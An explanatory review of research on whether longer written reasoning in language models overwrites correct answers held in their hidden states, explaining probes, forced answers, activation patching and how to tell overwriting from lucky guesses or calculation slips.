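# When extended reasoning overwrites correct latent knowledge in language models

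## How models reason in writing and how their hidden states are read

Large language models can write out their working before they answer a question, and reasoning models are trained to do so. On most hard problems the working improves their answers, but sometimes it reaches the correct answer and then ends at a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that takes images as well as text. The question was which animal would decrease if the gulls disappeared. When the researchers interrupted the model partway through its working and made it answer at once, it correctly answered krill. When they let the same run continue, it ended on herring, although the model had written that herring would increase.

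The early "krill" may have been a lucky guess, or the model may have held the right answer internally until the later text overwrote it. Telling these apart requires examining the model's internal state as it writes.

### From hidden states to tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces text one token at a time. It first turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every position in the text. These vectors are called hidden states, and each is identified by its position and layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

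Within a layer, a mechanism known as attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one. The model computes a weight for each position up to and including the current one, depending on how relevant its contents are, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

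p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high T spreads it out. The software draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same question can end in different answers, and some changes of answer are due only to chance.

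Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a hidden state never changes once the model has computed it. Later text can only add new states, which may affect the answer more than the earlier ones do. The model also has a fixed number of layers, and what the top layers compute at one position can get back to the bottom layers only through the sampled token. A model that writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input can therefore carry out a longer calculation than one pass through the layers allows. But it also reads back any wrong token it has sampled, as it would any other input.

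### Reasoning models

The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought, and a single instance of it is a reasoning trace. Reasoning models put the trace between two special markers and give the final answer after the second. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training recipe. Developers first fine-tune a model on worked examples, then apply reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model produces many traces, and training makes the tokens of the successful ones more probable. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so the individual steps don't have to be correct or match what the hidden states contain.

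Researchers disagree about what this training adds. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the original model catches up with the reasoning model when given enough attempts, which would mean that training mostly brings out abilities the original model already had. They also cite studies in which the reasoning model found solutions that the original model did not produce.

Reasoning normally improves accuracy on mathematical and multi-step problems, though the gains are smaller on some other kinds of task. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models with and without reasoning on mathematics and science benchmarks. Each model gained at least 30 percentage points, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from 38.1% correct to 82.4%. A run that loses a correct answer on a mathematical or multi-step problem is therefore an exception that needs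 explaining.

### Making the reasoning longer or shorter

To find out what longer reasoning does, an experimenter has to vary its length, and the methods for doing so are not interchangeable.

The mildest way to control how much a model reasons is to ask it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) prompted models with keywords such as "think harder" and a token budget, the maximum number of tokens the model should use for reasoning. For OpenAI's o-series models, they used the built-in low, medium and high effort settings instead. Reasoning traces got longer as the budget increased, but the correlation was modest. For a condition without reasoning, the researchers switched off thinking mode in Anthropic's Claude models and gave open models such as DeepSeek-R1 an empty trace. A model's answer in this condition is its direct answer. Reasoning could not be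 switched off in the o-series models, so their comparison starts at low effort.

Gema and colleagues also let response length vary naturally. They sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. This holds the question constant and avoids any side effect of mentioning a budget. But it doesn't establish whether greater length causes errors, since a response may be long because the model has already made a mistake.

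A more forceful method is to edit the trace while the model is producing it. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, call this budget forcing. They shorten the reasoning by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker, which moves the model on to its answer, and lengthen it by suppressing that marker and appending "Wait". Their model, s1-32B, counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop; after "Wait" it recounted and arrived at three. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, forcing raised its accuracy from 50% to 57%. Further insertions helped little, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) also adds "Wait", repeating it until the trace reaches an exact length, from 256 to 16,384 tokens.

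*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most, if not all, of the relation between length and accuracy in this setup to the cap on length. The resulting curves can slope upwards simply because models do badly when cut off, which is no evidence that they would gain by continuing past their natural stopping point. In the same paper, adding "Wait" had inconsistent effects, with s1's performance rising at the fourth insertion and falling at the fifth. The word also suggests that something is wrong, so if the answer then changes, the suggestion may be responsible rather than the extra length.

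### Probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one hidden state and returns a probability for each of a set of labels, for instance the options of a multiple-choice question:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights with one row per label, and b contains one constant per label. Multiplying a row of W by h, number by number, and adding up the products gives the score for that row's label. The softmax is the one above with T = 1.

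Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers instead of thousands, and that the labels were "krill" and "herring". Let the row for krill be (2, −1) with constant 0, and the row for herring (−1, 1) with constant 0.5. Early in a trace the hidden state is (1, 0.5). Then:

- krill scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 + 0 = 1.5
- herring scores −1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0

The softmax gives krill a probability of e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0), or about 0.82. Further on, the hidden state is (0.2, 1). Krill now scores −0.6 and herring 1.3, so the probability of krill falls to 0.13. The two labels are equally probable wherever 3h₁ − 2h₂ = 0.5, which is a straight line in the plane of possible hidden states. The probe is linear in the sense that it can only divide the space with flat boundaries.

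To find W and b, researchers run the model on many questions whose labels they know and save the hidden state from a chosen layer and position. They then adjust W and b to make the average of −ln p small, where p is the probability the probe gives to the true label. If krill is the true label, this penalty is 0.20 for the first state in the example and 2.04 for the second. They don't change the language model. They test the probe on questions held out from training, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training questions.

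*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure at realistic scale. For each layer, the researchers trained a separate probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, using 10,000 mathematics problems for training and 1,000 for testing per dataset. The probes predicted whether the chain of thought would end in a correct answer, and the data were balanced so that guessing would score 50%. Before the model had written anything, the probes scored between 60% and 76.4%. A classifier given only the text scored between 53.5% and 69.1%, so the probes were probably picking up some information that was also available from the wording of the problems. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, which affects what can be concluded when a probe reads an answer from a hidden state.

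The choice of label matters at least as much as the type of probe. Researchers can train a probe to predict the correct answer, the answer the model will eventually give, or the chance that the model will succeed. The first two are the same when the model ends up right. In the krill case they differ, so a perfect probe for the correct answer would output "krill" throughout, while one for the model's final answer would output "herring" throughout.

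A linear probe on a single token can miss the relevant information in a trace of several thousand tokens, since that information may sit at only a few positions. An attention probe instead combines all the positions. It scores each hidden state h_t with a learned vector, converts the scores into weights a_t that add up to 1, and applies a linear classifier to the weighted average Σ a_t h_t. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's own final answer on MMLU-Redux, a set of four-option exam questions. On held-out questions, the best attention probe scored 87.98% and the best linear probe 31.85%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A control attention probe trained on random labels scored only 28.24%, which suggests that the architecture alone does not explain the high accuracy. The 87.98% is an average over all positions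 in the trace, so it does not show how early the answer becomes readable, which would require measuring accuracy at each position.

For yes-or-no labels, such as whether an answer is correct, researchers often report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.3, the positive scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.67. AUROC requires no threshold and does not depend on how common positives are, so it can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are losses, and a detector catches 40 of them but also raises false alarms on a tenth of the other 950. Those rates are respectable, but 95 of the detector's 135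 alarms are false.

### Forced answers and patching

The simplest way to learn what a model would answer at some point in its reasoning is to make it answer there. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) splits the trace into steps R₁ to R_n. To get the forced answer A_i, it discards everything after step R_i, appends the end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and lets the model complete it. Repeating this at every step gives a trajectory from A₀, the answer with no reasoning, to A_n, the answer after the whole trace. For multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues use a finer measure, taking the probabilities of the four option letters instead of a single sampled answer.

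Nguyen and colleagues sampled eight forced answers at each of many points in a trace, which helps to separate real changes from sampling chance. One of their cases comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that models often answer with common falsehoods. In its trace, gpt-oss-20b first accepted options A and B, then raised a possible exception for trade secrets, and finally settled on B alone. The share of correct forced answers dropped during this reasoning and did not recover at any later point they tested.

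Interrupting a model to force an answer does not always stop its reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B showed signs of continuing to reason inside the answer in nearly half of early exits, whereas gpt-oss-20b hardly ever did. The wording of the interruption also matters, though less. Caldarella and colleagues interrupted with "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". When they reworded this prompt, their estimates of when the correct answer first appeared stayed highly correlated with the original estimates, but changed more than they did with a new random seed.

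Probes and forced answers show what an observer can obtain from a model at a given point, but not whether a particular hidden state contributes to the final answer. To test that, researchers use activation patching. They save a hidden state from one run (the source), substitute it for the state at a matching layer and position in a second run (the target), and let the second run continue. In the krill example, the source could be the run that stopped early and the target the run that ended on herring. Suppose the score of krill minus the score of herring is 3 in the source and −2 in the target. If the patch raises the target's value to 1, it has restored (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)), or 60%, of the gap between the runs, and the state at that layer and position affects the answer. A patch from an unrelated run serves as a control, because any foreign vector can disturb the output. Even with the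 control, the patched run combines states that might never occur together in ordinary use. Patching and probing also require access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can use them only on open models and can test the strongest commercial models only through their behaviour.

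## What it means for reasoning to overwrite a correct answer

In the krill run, the model's forced answer was correct, but its final answer was wrong. This is an answer loss, which is any change from a correct direct or forced answer to a wrong final answer. An answer loss counts as overwriting only if the model knew the correct answer and the further reasoning caused the change.

Suppose a user asks a model: if today is Tuesday, what day will it be in 100 days? The options are (A) Wednesday, (B) Thursday, (C) Friday and (D) Saturday. Fourteen weeks make 98 days, which leaves two, so the answer is Thursday. Made to answer at once, the model picks Thursday. Left to reason, it gets to Thursday again, then writes that today should count as day 1, which would make day 100 a Wednesday, and answers A. To say that the reasoning overwrote the correct answer is to assert four things:

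1. The model represented "Thursday" before the reasoning or early in it.
2. This representation amounted to knowledge.
3. The further reasoning caused the final answer to be wrong.
4. Losses of this kind happen under conditions that one can specify.

Premises 1 to 3 are about a single run, and all three could be true of that run even if such losses followed no pattern. Premise 4 extends the claim beyond that run.

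### What would support or refute each premise

A probe or forced answer that gives Thursday early in the run supports premise 1. But a probe applied just before the model writes the name of a day may be detecting the next word rather than a conclusion, because the hidden state must already contain whatever produces that word.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using synthetic puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B had solved correctly. They probed the model's hidden states at the token just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to name with 96.6% accuracy. Another, trained on the same hidden states, predicted its final answer with 22.1% accuracy, against 18.6% for guessing. When Qwen3-8B answered exam questions in thinking mode, the pattern reversed, and the final answer was easier to decode than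 the candidate it was about to name. The model, task and type of probe all differed, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. For the Tuesday question, a probe would be convincing if it predicted Thursday when the model was about to write something else.

Refuting premise 1 is harder, because a bad probe can miss information that is present. Han and colleagues could not reliably train a probe in one of their setups, and they warn against treating such a failure as evidence that the information is absent.

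Premise 2 requires at least a stable answer. The model should answer Thursday when sampled repeatedly and when the options are reordered, and it should also answer correctly when the question uses 200 days instead of 100. Answers that scatter across the options would be evidence against the premise.

Premise 3 is a causal claim, so it needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. One forced answer and one continuation are only one draw each. Macar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is inadequate for judging causal influence, and they resample the text after a chosen point many times. If 19 of 20 forced answers at some point are Thursday but only 8 of 20 continuations end on Thursday, then continuing does harm. If 19 of 20 continuations also end on Thursday, the failed run was an unlucky draw. The text of that run may still have led it to Wednesday,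 but that would be no reason to expect longer reasoning to hurt.

Another control is to restart the model from scratch with the same total number of tokens, as Bulut (2026) does in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. If the restarts fail as often as the continuations, the problem is with reasoning about this question at this length. If they fail less often, the text written so far is pushing the model toward wrong answers. Bulut tested whether partial traces help, and found that continuing beat restarting in all nine cases where the token totals matched exactly. All nine came from traces that had become reliable by their last checkpoint, so they provide little evidence about traces that go wrong.

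A researcher can look for the step responsible by altering one step and checking whether the answer changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) does this by slightly changing the numbers in a step. Macar and colleagues found that, in decision-making tasks, edits using text the model didn't generate had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. If the answer stays the same after such an edit, that is therefore only weak evidence that the step didn't matter.

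Premise 4 requires a condition that predicts losses on new questions, and difficulty is the obvious confounder. Hard questions tend to have unstable answers and end wrong, so almost any feature they share will correlate with losses. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts from the first tokens of a trace whether it will succeed. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 across problems at the fourth token, but only 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem. It had picked up differences between problems, with no detectable information about how a given attempt was going.

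A better test holds the question fixed and changes the condition. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) placed one false sentence about a picture at the start of the reasoning of ten image-reading models. On questions about everyday scenes that the models solved unaided, they recovered the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 94% after a neutral sentence. The experiment specifies in advance a condition under which text in a reasoning trace can stop a model from giving an answer it would otherwise give. But because the researchers inserted the sentence, the result doesn't show how often such sentences appear in unedited reasoning.

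### Erased, unused or outweighed

The word "overwritten" comes from computer storage, where new data replace old. For the Tuesday question, it could mean that the model's states no longer contain the answer Thursday. It could also mean that the states still contain Thursday but this has no effect on the final answer, or that it still makes Thursday more likely but something else has a stronger effect.

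In an ordinary transformer, the first of these cannot happen, because at every layer a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones. For each token, the software stores keys, which help determine how much attention later positions give it, and values, which contain the information passed to those positions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that these never change for past tokens, so the software can reuse them. If a probe detects "Thursday" in the hidden state at position 40, it will still detect "Thursday" there after 4,000 more tokens.

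Further reasoning changes what later positions read. Suppose that one early state carries "Thursday" and has an attention score of 2, while ten other states score 0. The early state gets e² / (e² + 10), or 42%, of the attention. If the sentence about day 1 then adds a state with a score of 4, the early state's share falls to e² / (e² + 10 + e⁴), or 10%, although its contents have not changed.

Some systems do discard information, either by keeping only the most recent states or by replacing old text with a summary. Even then, later states may still contain information from the discarded ones. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) put a secret code in a prompt and dropped its stored states. Immediately afterwards, Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, still picked the code from four candidates every time. The much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B picked it 32% of the time,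 not far above the 25% expected by chance.

Literal overwriting does occur in models with linear attention, which compress the past into a matrix of fixed size. In a version described in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), each new token has a key k, a value v and a writing strength β. If k has length 1 and the matrix used to return o for it, then after the update it returns:

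(1 − β)o + βv

With β = 0.8, a fifth of the old content remains. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) adds that once the matrix exceeds its capacity, new entries also damage older ones whose keys overlap with theirs. Models whose tokens attend in both directions are a further exception, because a new token changes the keys and values at every position (*Esoteric Language Models*, 2025).

Finding the correct answer in an ordinary transformer's hidden states doesn't show whether the model failed to use it or other information outweighed it. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) patched states from reasoning traces into runs that answered directly. For over 99% of school mathematics problems, including many whose trace had ended in a wrong answer, at least one patch produced the correct answer. When they replaced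 the successful states with random vectors of equal size, only 20.7% of the patches still worked. The original states therefore contained something sufficient for a correct answer in another run, but the experiment doesn't show whether the failed run used it.

Researchers can test whether the early answer was outweighed or unused by deleting it from the failed run. They either subtract the direction that a probe found or block later positions from attending to the states that carry the answer. Suppose the margin, the score of Thursday minus the score of Wednesday, is −2 when the model answers. If deletion lowers the margin to −5, the early answer was contributing 3 and was outweighed. If the margin stays at −2, the early answer was unused. Deleting a random direction of the same size serves as a control.

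Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied tiny models trained to match brackets. A probe could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but deleting that information did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one.

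A null result could also mean that the early Thursday is a backup, which takes over only when the main path fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) constructs a backup component and an irrelevant one that look identical in the intact model, and removing either one alone has the same effect. To check for a backup here, the researcher would also delete the sentence about day 1. Suppose that raises the margin to +3. If removing the early answer as well brings the margin back to 0, the answer was usable and the sentence had kept it from having an effect. If the margin stays at +3, the model did not rely on the early answer.

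Deleting the competing text can show whether a model is able to use the evidence that remains. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct worked solutions that ended in a wrong answer line. Several models with about 7 billion parameters followed the line nearly every time, whereas one with 32 billion did so in about 1% of cases. When the answer line was removed and the steps were kept, even a 3-billion-parameter model was right 96% of the time. The correct steps were therefore usable, but the experiment doesn't show whether they had any influence while the wrong line was present. The work of Lyu and colleagues leaves the same question open. Models that adopted the false sentence still attended to the relevant object in the picture, which suggests outweighing but does not prove that the evidence raised the right answer's score.

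Adding an answer is a weaker test than removing one, because it shows what a direction in the hidden states can do at a strength the experimenter chose, which may differ from what it did in the failed run. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), shifting hidden states along a probe's answer direction changed the final answer. In *ChainSearch* (2026), probes could detect whether the reasoning was correct, but shifting hidden states along the probes' directions did not consistently improve it.

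### Cases that resemble overwriting

Several other outcomes of the Tuesday question are easy to mistake for overwriting. The direct answers in the table come from ten hypothetical draws, and the last column gives the premise that fails.

| Case | Direct answer | Latent answer early in the trace | Forced answer midway | Final answer | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Thursday, 10 of 10 | Thursday | Thursday | Wednesday | None of 1 to 3 |
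| Lucky guess abandoned | Thursday, 3 of 10 | Unstable | Thursday on this draw | Wednesday | 2 |
| Performative reasoning | Thursday, 10 of 10 | Thursday | Thursday | Thursday | 3 |
| Wasted but harmless length | Thursday, 3 of 10 | None before the first solution | Thursday | Thursday | 3 |
| Calculation slip | Thursday, 3 of 10 | None | Saturday | Saturday | 1 |
| Correct trace, wrong stated answer | Thursday, 3 of 10 | None before the first solution | Thursday | Wednesday | 3 |

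If the researcher draws each answer only once, a lucky guess produces the same sequence as overwriting, and chance alone can make such sequences common. If a model guesses independently among the four options at ten points in the trace and once more at the end, the probability that it picks Thursday at least once and then ends on another day is (1 − 0.75¹⁰) × 0.75, or 71%. Real forced answers are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative, but it is a reason not to count every passing correct answer as something the model knew. Many cases will also lie between knowledge and guessing. Bulut made eight attempts from each of 148 ambiguous points in traces, and at 55 of them the model succeeded three to five times.

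Performative reasoning is written reasoning that continues after the model has internally settled on an answer and does not change that answer. In this version of the example, the model has the answer, Thursday, from the start, and the steps it writes make no difference. Boppana and colleagues measure the effect by comparing how early a probe or forced answer predicts the final answer with how early a second language model can identify it from the text. On easy exam questions, the second model identified the answer much later than the probe or forced answer predicted it.

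When the extra length is wasted but harmless, the early steps work out the answer. The model calculates Thursday, gives that answer, and then checks it twice more. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work on simple arithmetic in which the first solution was already correct in over 92% of cases, while later solutions took up about 40% of the tokens. On simple puzzles, however, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning models often reached the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, which is harmless only if the model returns to the correct solution.

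In the calculation slip, the model has no answer before it starts reasoning. It writes that fourteen weeks make 96 days, then counts four days on from Tuesday to Saturday. The reasoning causes the error but doesn't overwrite a correct answer. This case is hard to confirm, because a probe can fail to find an answer that the model does have.

Finally, the trace may conclude with Thursday while the reply gives A. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic version of this. In 27% of its traces, Qwen3-8B wrote a box notation used for final answers, which biased its answer letter towards A, and its accuracy fell between the 90% point of the trace and the end. Someone who saw only the forced and final answers would mistake this for overwriting. The answer can also be missing from the reply altogether. *A minimal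 probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 55 failed traces on a counting task in which the computed number never reached the visible reply.

### Why accuracy with and without reasoning cannot settle it

The easiest evidence to collect is a model's accuracy with and without reasoning. But the difference between the two is a net figure. If G is the share of questions that go from wrong to right with reasoning, and L the share that go from right to wrong, then:

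accuracy with reasoning − direct accuracy = G − L

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, report accuracy with and without reasoning for 25 tasks. On an object-counting task, reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41% to 80%, but anywhere from 0% to 20% of questions could still have gone from right to wrong. On film recommendations, reasoning lowered the same model's accuracy from 63% to 53%, so between 10% and 47% of questions must have gone from right to wrong.

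Even when a model clearly answers a question correctly without reasoning and incorrectly with it, this doesn't show that reasoning overwrote the correct answer. The two answers come from separate runs, and in this setup the prompts carry different instructions, so the hidden states differ even at the end of the prompt. The run that reasoned may never have represented the correct answer. Forcing the model to answer at several points in a single trace gives stronger evidence, and Ballon and colleagues use this method to sort questions into stable correct, gained, lost and stable wrong. The intermediate answers matter as well as the first and last, since *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) shows that traces with similar final accuracy can differ in how probability moves among the candidate answers during reasoning.

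The direct answer may also contain reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from writing out its working. When explicitly told not to show any working, 29 open models still answered at length a third of the time. The researchers then began the answer for the model and allowed at most 16 more tokens. Reasoning raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on competition mathematics by 16.0 percentage points compared with these short answers, but by only 2.7 points compared with the answers it gave when merely asked for the result. The problem is growing because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

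## When an answer that a probe can read counts as knowledge

Suppose a model answers the Tuesday question with Wednesday, while a probe reads the correct answer, Thursday, from its hidden states. Whether this shows that the model knew the answer depends on what the researchers trained the probe to predict and how else the probe could have arrived at Thursday.

### Three targets for a probe

Researchers cite results from each of the three kinds of probe introduced earlier as evidence that a model "knows the answer". True-answer probes predict the correct answer, final-answer probes predict the model's own answer, and success probes predict whether the model will be right.

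In the failed Tuesday run, only an accurate true-answer probe would output Thursday. The final-answer probes that Boppana and colleagues trained can show that a model settled on an answer early, but not whether that answer was correct. The success probes that Afzal and colleagues trained can predict failure before the reasoning starts, but a predicted failure may only mean that the problem is hard.

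A probe trained to predict the true answer can reveal that a model has a latent correct answer when it gives a wrong one, but high overall accuracy does not prove that it has. The blog post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* describes linear probes for the true answer to 500 two-option exam questions, which Google's Gemma-3 27B answered after written reasoning. At the very end of the reasoning, the probes were about as accurate as the model, which answered 86% of the questions correctly. A probe that only predicted the model's choice would also have scored 86%. On the 14% of questions the model got wrong, however, that probe would score 0% and random guessing about 50%, so a score well above 50% on those questions would be evidence of a latent correct answer.

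Combining the other two targets can also identify the correct answer. With only two options, if the model picks A and a success probe predicts that A is wrong, the implied answer is B. With four options, the same reasoning rules out only A. One can instead apply the success probe to each option in turn, as if the model had given it, and take the one with the highest score.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

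In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a success probe in this way. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model's written answer was correct. The probes worked best when they read from the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a probe at that point had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for a probe at the end of the question and 0.75 for the best method based on output probabilities.

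The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This hardly helped on questions the model mostly got right. On questions where it usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one, or gave many different answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. On these questions, the hidden states distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than answer frequency did. But the probe could choose only from the sampled answers, so it could succeed only when at least one of the 30 was correct.

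### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, went further and asked whether a model can know an answer that it practically never gives. They start from a definition of knowledge that applies equally to outputs and hidden states. Take a question q, a set of plausible answers, and a scoring method S that gives each answer a number. Pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. Then:

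K_q = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K is the average of K_q over different wordings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the method ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

An external scoring method may use only the model's output probabilities. The researchers tested three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when prompted to judge it. Their internal method was a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had processed the question and answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal method gives a significantly higher average K than the best external method.

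One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B scored six candidates, of which two were correct, so there were eight pairs:

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
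| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K for this question | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

K measures only the order in which the probe ranks the answers. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so by this definition the model knew the answer perfectly. Yet the probe gave even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, so it would have rejected all six candidates if used as a yes-or-no classifier.

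The full experiment tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, whose answers are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe's K was higher than any external method's in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to 0.70 against 0.50. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

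On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2% when the count includes only questions for which the model also produced no correct answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. These answers are hard to obtain by sampling. When the probe chose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It rose to 32.0% when the missing reference answers were added to the samples.

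The 40% is the gap between the probe and the three external methods the researchers tried, but the definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method. The strongest of the three was asking the model to judge a proposed answer, and a better way of asking might narrow the gap. The researchers also used only one wording per question, to limit costs. Because the models answered directly, without written reasoning, the experiment shows that answers can be latent but doesn't test whether reasoning displaces them.

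### Middle layers against the last layer

The idea that a model can lose a correct answer before it produces its output is older than reasoning models. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for this loss within a single pass through the layers. They gave models classification tasks preceded by worked examples with either correct or wrong labels. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the hidden state at each layer, to see what the model would answer there. Accuracy tended to rise from layer to layer when the labels were correct, but when they were wrong it rose in much the same way at first and then fell.

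When Halawi and colleagues switched off every layer of GPT-J after the sixteenth, its accuracy after wrong examples rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, still well short of the 65.5% it reached after correct examples. Doing the same in GPT-NeoX raised accuracy by less than a point. They traced part of the damage to certain late attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer, which copied labels from the false examples. Removing five of these heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples, averaged over 14 datasets. They called the pattern "overthinking", referring to additional layers rather than longer written reasoning, and it appeared only after misleading examples.

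Later work has found that correct information often survives to the last layer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe on a middle layer distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The model's output score for "yes" minus its score for "no" did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.887. This difference was above zero for every conclusion, but it was generally larger for valid ones. Moving the cutoff from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

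Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities, but a badly placed cutoff obscures it. That explanation fits yes-or-no verdicts, but it can't account for the two earlier results. Halawi and colleagues had already corrected for this kind of bias by comparing each label's probability with its own median across the dataset. In *Inside-Out*, shifting all the candidates' scores by the same amount wouldn't change their order, and therefore wouldn't change K. The outputs probably miss more when the task is recalling obscure facts than when it is giving simple verdicts.

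Villuri and colleagues also ran the most important test for a latent answer, which uses questions the model got wrong. A 4-billion-parameter model misjudged 82 conclusions, and a probe trained only on other logical structures recovered the correct verdict for 63.4% of them. That is better than a coin flip, but it is weak evidence that the model knew the correct answer in any particular case.

### Other ways a probe could find the answer

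The hidden states also contain the question. A sufficiently powerful probe could read "Tuesday" and "100 days" from them and do the arithmetic itself, in which case Thursday would be the probe's answer rather than the model's. Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task in 2019 to check for this, and Villuri and colleagues build on it. Researchers give every word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word recurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the model's hidden states should not encode them, so any success is due to the probe. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control, only the difference of 7 points counts as evidence about the model.

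Linear probes seem to have little capacity to solve problems on their own. In another task from Villuri and colleagues, the prompt listed an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position. With four to six moves, a linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.58, although the prompt contained everything needed to work out the answer. The objection is even weaker for facts, because training on other couples can't teach a probe whom a particular singer married. Gekhman and colleagues also removed any test questions from the training set.

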